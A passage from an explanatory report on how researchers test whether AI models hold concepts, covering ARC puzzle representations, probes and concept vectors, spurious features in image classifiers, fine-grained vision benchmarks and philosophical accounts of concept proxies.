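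In the early layers of Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles with similar layouts were closest together. In later layers, the action (such as recolouring or moving an object) mattered most. At the layer where this was clearest, the figure was 73.4 per cent for puzzles with the same action, 64.5 per cent for those with the same concept and 57.7 per cent for those with the same selector. Among puzzles that looked alike, the figure for actions was less than two points lower, so visual resemblance explains little of it.

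The selector usually decides whether a puzzle is about "inside" or "above". The model could represent these concepts clearly despite the low figure for selectors, because the measure depends on overall similarity and most of the model's activity could reflect something else. In the small network trained with three examples, puzzles about enlarging objects formed one group, and within it, puzzles about objects inside a region were separate from those about objects outside it. People might also sort these puzzles by what they have to do to the grid, and no human comparison exists to rule this out. The researchers did not change the activity to see whether the answers changed, so the grouping may play no part in how the model solves the puzzles.

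### Five uses of one rule

A person who has worked out the rule of a puzzle can do more with it than fill in one grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, a test released in September 2026, adapted the potemkin experiments to ARC puzzles. After seeing a puzzle's examples, a model had to do five things, each in a new conversation:

- write a Python program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows it
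- make a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid

The researchers checked the answers with a program that implements the rule. To pass a puzzle, a model had to succeed at all five tasks, including all five judgements about pairs. The puzzles were 400 public ARC puzzles, which the models had probably seen in training, and 50 new ones. The table gives percentages for five models, all since overtaken by newer ones. The expected figure is what the model would score if its successes at the five tasks were independent.

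| Model | Usual test, public puzzles | All five uses | All five, expected | Usual test, new puzzles | All five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 40.0 | 45 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 30.2 | 64 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 34.0 | 31 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 8.1 | 24 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 20.1 | 17 | 2 |

Kimi did worst on the usual test, but when models had to use the rule in all five ways to pass, it passed nearly twice as many public puzzles as MiniMax. Much of the drop from the usual score comes from having five chances to fail instead of one. All the models passed more puzzles than they would have if their successes on the five uses were independent, which is expected if some puzzles are easier than others.

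The researchers tested whether asking different questions reveals more failures than repeating the same one, using 20 puzzles for which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks. Asking about the rule in five different ways exposed at least one failure 25.5 per cent of the time, while asking in one way five times did so 20.2 per cent of the time, so most of the failures would have appeared with repetition alone. Without the task of making a new pair, the rates were almost the same, at 15.0 per cent for different questions and 14.4 per cent for repeated ones.

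A correct program gives a stricter check than a correct definition in words, because a computer can run it. Beger, Yi and Mitchell looked at cases in which a model had written a correct program but answered another question wrongly. On the public puzzles, the program matched the wrong answer in only 21 per cent of these cases, so most of the errors did not come from consistently applying a slightly different rule. But a correct program will conflict with most wrong answers anyway, so the error rates are more informative. By the paper's counts, models that had written a correct program for a public puzzle misjudged about 7 per cent of the pairs, failed to make a valid new pair 16 per cent of the time and failed to work backwards 10 per cent of the time. On the new puzzles, these figures were about 19, 40 and 30 per cent.

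Some of these errors look more like slips in applying a rule than signs that the model lacks the rule. When the researchers tested GPT-5.4's programs for the 20 puzzles on thousands of additional grids, every program was still correct on all of them. But when they repeated the other four tasks with new material, the model failed at least once in ten rounds on 15 of the puzzles. The model has to produce a grid one token at a time, and it can make mistakes along the way that a computer running the program would not.

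Models most often wrongly accepted pairs that contained errors made by people. On the new puzzles, GPT-5.4 accepted 47 per cent of these pairs, and the other models accepted between 60 and 71 per cent. GPT-5.4 accepted none of the pairs in which a program had changed a colour. A person's wrong answer often comes from a plausible but mistaken idea of the rule, so it serves as a close contrast category. Some of these answers may also follow a different rule that fits the examples, and accepting one of those would be consistent with everything the model was shown.

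Beger, Yi and Mitchell did not give people the five tasks. They kept a new puzzle only if at least one colleague other than its author could solve it in the usual way. This shows that the puzzle was solvable, but not that the colleague could also have written the program or worked backwards. The models' low scores therefore don't show how far people would outperform them.

Newer models score much higher on the usual test. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 scored above 90 per cent on both the original ARC puzzles and their harder successors. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September 2026 on a later series, in which a model must discover the rules of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it. These scores don't include an analysis of the models' stated rules, so they cannot show whether the newer models rely on the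 intended concepts more often than o3 did.

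## Evidence from inside the network

Mondorf and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity on grid puzzles but did not alter it. On the account that Freiesleben gives, that is half of the evidence a researcher needs. A part of a model represents a concept, he proposes, if it meets two conditions:

1. *Coactivation*: the part becomes active when the model receives instances of the concept.
2. *Functional role*: removing or altering the part takes away or changes the work that the concept does in the model's output.

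The part can be a single unit or something larger, such as a pattern across a whole layer. A part that represented addition would be active whenever the network added, and removing it would make the network fail sums it used to get right.

Whether a unit meets both conditions depends on the items a researcher uses. On ordinary photographs, a unit that tracks stripes could meet both for the concept of a zebra, so the researcher still needs photographs of spotted zebra foals and striped sofas.

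Freiesleben finds that single units rarely meet even the first condition well. He examines network dissection, a 2017 method that compares the region of a picture to which a unit responds with the region that people have marked as, say, an airplane. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. The method's inventors credited a unit with a concept for a score of just 0.04, and even the best units they showed scored no more than 0.3. In one ResNet image classifier of the time, as many as 37 units counted as airplane units.

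When researchers later removed units of this kind, accuracy on the affected classes fell by only about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one extreme case. Freiesleben takes this as evidence against the claim that the units represent the concepts. But if dozens of units respond to airplanes, the rest may make up for any that are removed. Removing all 37 at once would be a better test. Freiesleben expects that this would also do little harm, but he infers this from the earlier results.

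### From probes to concept vectors

A network can also spread a concept over many units, so researchers often look for a direction in a layer's activity. The activity of a layer with 1,000 units is a list of 1,000 numbers, which we can think of as a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions. To find a direction for basketballs, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Collect pictures of basketballs and pictures of other things.
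2. Run each picture through the trained network and record the layer's activity.
3. Train a probe, such as a logistic regression, to separate the two sets of points with a flat boundary.
4. Take the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the basketballs. This is the concept activation vector, *v*.

A successful probe bears only on the first of Freiesleben's conditions. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced a way of using the vector to investigate the second. Let *a* be the layer's activity for a picture, and let *h*(*a*) be the score that the rest of the network computes from it for some label. The vector's effect on the score is the rate at which the score rises as the activity moves a small distance ε in the direction of *v*:

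*S* = lim (ε → 0) [*h*(*a* + ε*v*) − *h*(*a*)] ÷ ε = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*

The gradient ∇*h*(*a*) lists how quickly the score changes with each unit's activity. Multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in *v* and adding up the results gives *S*. If *S* is positive, a little more of the concept raises the score. Researchers usually report the share of a class's pictures for which *S* is positive. With a vector for stripes and the label "zebra", a share close to 1 would mean that more stripes raise the "zebra" score for nearly every picture of a zebra. Freiesleben mentions that the method revealed that a classifier associated aprons with women.

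The vector can still mean "orange" if basketballs are the only orange things in the collection. Suppose a layer has just two units. The first outputs 1 for orange things and 0 for everything else, and the second does the same for round things. The network's "basketball" score is three times the first unit's output, so it ignores shape. The table shows what a researcher would find with three collections of pictures, using a probe that always draws the boundary that leaves the widest gap.

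| Pictures used to find the vector | Vector (orange, round) | Effect on "basketball" score |
|---|---|---|
| Basketballs against white footballs and grey chairs | (1, 0) | 3 |
| The same, with orange traffic cones among the other things | (0.71, 0.71) | 2.1 |
| Round things against other things, with colours balanced | (0, 1) | 0 |

In the first row, the researcher would label the vector "basketball" although it means "orange". Adding traffic cones corrects the vector, but moving along it still raises the score, because this adds orange as well as roundness. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the network uses the whole concept of a basketball. Only in the third row is it clear that shape makes no difference to the score. Researchers therefore need to test a concept's features separately as well as together.

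### Why examples do not settle the meaning

In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) argues that this is a general problem. In all the methods he reviews, people specify or recognise a concept from a limited set of instances, which never settles what the concept means. Where people see an airplane, a network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Räz connects this to Quine's argument about the indeterminacy of reference, according to which pointing at something does not settle what a word for it refers to.

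Methods that pick the best label from a fixed list can also choose the wrong label if the right one is not on the list. Network dissection has this weakness because it can detect only concepts that someone has already marked in the pictures.

Räz still thinks the methods provide some evidence that networks learn how concepts are related. A network trained to label scenes such as airfields and hangars developed units that seemed to detect airplanes, although "airplane" was not one of its labels. This is evidence about the concept of an airplane only if the units detect more than shiny tubes.

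Räz suggests two remedies. The first is to look for the same concept with several methods that work differently. For example, a researcher could compare a concept vector with the result of feature visualisation, which constructs an image that makes a unit as active as possible. He considers the two methods independent enough that agreement between them should raise our confidence, though it could never be conclusive.

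They may be less independent than he suggests, since people have to interpret the constructed images and may see what they expect. The images also vary a lot with the settings. Freiesleben shows three images constructed for the same unit, in which people might see cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies.

Räz's second remedy is to create synthetic data in which the parts and textures of things are also labeled. A designer could then include airplanes that are not shiny and shiny tubes that are not airplanes, like the minimal pairs that experimenters use to test a model's answers. Räz expects the main difficulty to be finding a principled way to decide which intermediate concepts to label.

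### Oxen, carts and palm trees

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) combines a search for suspicious neurons with a test on synthetic pictures. The paper studies ResNet50v2, a more extensively trained version of ResNet-50 that newer classifiers have replaced.

The tool SemanticLens finds the pictures that make a neuron most active and crops them to the relevant part. It then passes these crops to a second model, which represents images and text in the same space, and averages the resulting representations. If the average is close to the second model's representation of "palm tree", the neuron probably responds to palm trees or something that tends to appear with them.

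For the label "ox", the researchers listed valid features, such as curved horns and a wide muzzle, and spurious ones, such as palm trees, carts and Indian people. These spurious features were common in the training pictures of oxen, some of which showed farmers ploughing. SemanticLens matched spurious features to several of the neurons that contributed to the "ox" score.

The researchers then used an image generator to make pictures that contained the spurious features but no ox, and compared their "ox" scores with those of real ox photographs. They measured the difference by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen ox photograph scores higher than a randomly chosen generated picture. The AUC was above 0.98 when the generated pictures showed only one of the three features. It fell to 0.91 for pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, and the classifier put "ox" among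 its top five labels for more than half of these pictures.

Real oxen nearly always scored higher than the surroundings alone, so ResNet50v2 had learned more about oxen than where they usually appear. But the surroundings together were often enough to put "ox" among the five highest-ranked labels. The classifier has to fill those five places even when no label fits, so this result is less serious than it sounds. The generated pictures also test only for false alarms. Testing whether the classifier recognises an ox without the usual surroundings would require pictures of oxen in places such as snow or a car park.

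Dreyer and colleagues examined 26 other labels and found none for which the classifier relied on valid features alone. It used snow to recognise shovels, for example, and children to recognise screwdrivers.

SemanticLens's names for neurons are less reliable than the test with generated pictures. Dreyer and colleagues say neuron 179 in one layer encodes long-furred animals on green grass, but elsewhere they associate it with Indian people. The neuron may respond to both, or one of the descriptions may be wrong. If the second model confuses a concept with something that often accompanies it, the names will reflect that confusion.

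Two neurons with similar names can also be used differently. Dreyer and colleagues point out that the stripes of a zebra and of a fish, the striped boarfish, have similar meanings, but that a classifier that has to tell the two animals apart may use them quite differently.

### When the probe succeeds and the answer fails

A model can also give wrong answers about differences that a probe can detect in its activity. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (June 2026), Yu, Xie and colleagues asked models to identify things such as dog breeds, and trained probes to identify the same things from the features that the models' vision parts produced. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models, LLaVA-1.5-7B from 2023 and Qwen3-VL from 2025, both since overtaken.

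| Pictures | Model | Multiple choice | Yes or no | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, ordinary photographs | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 58.8 | 77.6 | 62.5 |
| | Qwen3-VL | 92.3 | 81.4 | 55.7 |
| Dogs | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68.8 | 77.5 | 80.7 |
| | Qwen3-VL | 96.3 | 92.5 | 77.3 |
| Skin | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 41.8 | 59.6 | 81.3 |
| | Qwen3-VL | 66.5 | 67.7 | 72.5 |
| Aircraft, remote sensing | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 60.3 | 71.6 | 94.8 |
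| | Qwen3-VL | 71.3 | 62.9 | 96.0 |

The columns are not directly comparable, because the probes had to choose among all the categories, while the models chose from a restricted set of options or answered "yes" or "no". In the remote-sensing pictures, the probes identified about 95 per cent of the aircraft, even though their task was at least as hard as the models'. This strengthens the case that the models failed to use information they had about these pictures.

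A failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks the information. On ordinary photographs of aircraft, Qwen3-VL chose the right option 92 per cent of the time, much better than the probe did. It could hardly have done so if its visual features had not contained useful information, though Yu and colleagues take the low probe scores as a sign that the features do not separate these aircraft well enough. The probe had 100 kinds of aircraft to choose from, and a linear probe can miss differences that a flat boundary cannot capture.

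When a probe succeeds and the model's answer is wrong, the network contains the information but the model does not use it properly to answer. The model may still lack the concept. The probe learned from labelled pictures which features go with which name, and the model may have seen few such pictures or none. Someone who could see the differences between aircraft but had never learned their names would show a similar pattern. Even this comparison may overstate what the model can do, because the probe used the researchers' labels to learn which differences to look for.

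Yu and colleagues suggest that such specialised categories are rare in the models' training data, so the models never connected the features with the names. Further training on specialised pictures improved the answers substantially, which supports this explanation. Gideoni and colleagues produced the same kind of failure by leaving zebras out of their models' captions, and the likely remedy was again more pictures with names.

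Probes at several stages of a network can show where it loses information. A probe using LLaVA's original visual features identified 79.8 per cent of birds from 200 categories. The figure fell to 73.2 per cent after the adapter had converted these features for the language model. Retraining the adapter on captions that named the exact category raised it to 75.1 per cent. The adapter therefore lost some of the detail needed to tell birds apart but kept most of it.

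Sometimes the wording of a question causes the error. Yu and colleagues added misleading hints to questions about birds, such as that the bird seemed to be a black-footed albatross. On yes-or-no questions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL, an older model from 2025, fell from 71.5 to 28.7 per cent. The hints changed only the text, so the vision part of the model presumably produced the same features. A tester who saw only the answers to questions with hints would find a persistent error that had little to do with whether the model could recognise the bird.

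Yu and colleagues also tested models that can generate pictures as well as recognise them. A probe using features from Bagel, a 2025 model, identified 82.4 per cent of real bird photographs but only 36.6 per cent of the pictures Bagel generated from the names of the same categories. The researchers conclude that Bagel's features can distinguish these birds, but that the model has not properly connected their names with how they look. Some of the drop may have other causes, since generated pictures can differ from photographs in many ways, and generating a bird takes more than knowing what it looks like.

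### Detecting ambition in a text

Choosing examples that differ only in the concept is even harder when the concept is abstract. In *What are They Thinking?* (May 2026), Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues made such examples for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They took sentences from old books as templates and had GPT-4o write two new texts with the structure of each template, one with the concept and one without. They kept a pair only if GPT-4o, given a separate prompt, labelled the two texts differently.

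In one pair, Jake says he aims to reach a million followers this year, and Sarah says she needs the followers to see something. The sentences are similar in structure but differ in too many words to be a minimal pair.

The researchers trained probes on the activity of seven open models from 2024. In Llama-3-8B, the probe for ambition was right 81 per cent of the time at the first layer and about 91 per cent in the middle and last layers. Probes with only 80 adjustable numbers, instead of up to 4,096, were still right at least 80 per cent of the time at these layers.

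The researchers' probe achieved 87 per cent without using any of the model's layers. They gave it the average of the lists of numbers that represent the tokens before the model processes them in context. This average contains no information about word order, so the probe must have relied on which words were in the text. Words such as "aim" and "reach" may be more common in texts about ambition, which would make them a spurious feature.

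Two of the study's checks cannot rule this out. When the researchers trained probes on random labels or scrambled texts and tested them on the original examples, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent. This would have happened whatever feature the original probes had detected, because the new training data no longer connected any feature with the right label.

The researchers also tested whether the probes could follow a concept through a longer text. For each concept, they had a language model write 50 stories of 32 sentences, in which only the two sentences linking the paragraphs expressed the concept. When they applied the ambition probe after each word, its average output rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell below 0.5 elsewhere. An average over all the words so far did not show this pattern, and the researchers conclude that the models do more than register which words are present.

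That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. An average over the whole story changes slowly whatever it measures, and a detector that looked only at the words in the current sentence could rise and fall as the probe did. Cue-conflict items would be a better test. For example, "He had no aim in life" contains a word typical of ambition but describes someone without it. "She practised until three every morning" suggests ambition without using such words.

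Even a probe that passed this test would meet only the first of Freiesleben's conditions. Abdelwahab and colleagues measured activity without changing it, and they left the question of whether the concepts they detected influence what a model writes to later work.

### Features that a model can misapply

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a case in which researchers changed a model's activity. In 2024, a team at Anthropic found a feature, or direction in the model's activity, for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers don't have to choose a concept in advance with this method, but they still have to work out what each direction stands for.

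Beckmann and Queloz consider four criteria for comparing such a feature with a human concept:

- *Sensitivity*: the feature is active when the bridge comes up. It responded to descriptions in several languages and to pictures.
- *Specificity*: the feature is most active only when the bridge comes up. Otherwise it might stand for bridges or famous landmarks in general.
- *Causal role*: the feature affects what the model does. When the team held it at ten times its normal maximum, Claude answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.
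- *Possible misapplication*: the model can apply the feature wrongly as well as rightly.

Specificity is a useful addition to Freiesleben's coactivation condition. A vector that represented "orange" would be active for every basketball, but a specificity test that included traffic cones would show that it doesn't represent "basketball".

The intervention shows that the feature can control the model's answers, but it set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, which is far outside ordinary use. To test whether the model normally relies on the feature, researchers could switch it off and see whether the model can still answer questions about the bridge. They would also need to check that it still answers questions about other bridges. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that sparse autoencoders are controversial too, because they can split one feature into several, pick up statistical artefacts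 or find features that do not generalise to new data.

The fourth criterion is about what makes a response an error. A unit that detects stripes makes no mistake when it responds to a striped sofa, but a unit that represents zebras does. Some philosophers think a response can be an error as long as people can judge it right or wrong. Others think an internal state can be in error only if it has the function of representing something, such as zebras. A state can get a function from a history of selection for certain effects. Beckmann and Queloz accept the argument that training is such a history, because it preserves internal states that help the model predict correctly.

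But a state's history of selection may not settle its function. If every zebra in the training data had stripes and nothing else did, training would have preserved the same state whether we describe it as detecting zebras or stripes. Its response to a striped sofa would be an error if its function was to detect zebras, but correct if its function was to detect stripes. If the training data also contained correctly labeled striped sofas and spotted zebra foals, there would be more reason to say the state's function was to detect zebras. Researchers may therefore have to examine the training data as well as the network to decide whether a response is an error.

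### Concepts or proxies for concepts

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, argues that networks develop functional concept proxies, as an alternative to saying that they either have concepts or lack them. A proxy plays the same causal role as a concept in a certain set of tasks, but not in some other task. For example, a stripe detector could be a proxy for the concept of a zebra on photographs from a nature reserve, but it would fail in a furniture shop, where other things may be striped.

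Boge deliberately sets a modest standard for a concept, which is a fairly stable representation that its owner can revise and combine with others. He doubts that networks meet this standard, partly because concepts can grow richer through new connections. A biology student may at first know only that "epigenetics" sounds like "genetics", and later connect it with prions and the effects of diabetes. Boge thinks that training a network to minimise a single measure of error is arguably not enough to produce this flexibility. This argument is less convincing for chatbots than for image classifiers, because a chatbot can connect a word with new facts during a conversation. Boge expected that attributing concepts to networks would become easier to defend as they took in more kinds of input.

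His definition suggests that testers can look for a proxy by changing the task slightly and checking whether the network fails because a connection to another concept is missing or wrong. A single clear failure of this kind would be enough to expose one, but a network that has passed every test so far might still fail the next. Testers also need people's results on the changed task for comparison.

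A proxy can also outperform human concepts. Boge worries that networks may succeed in science by using features of the data that people have no concept for, improving predictions without improving understanding. Concept vectors could not reveal such features because, as Freiesleben points out, a researcher would first have to supply examples of them.
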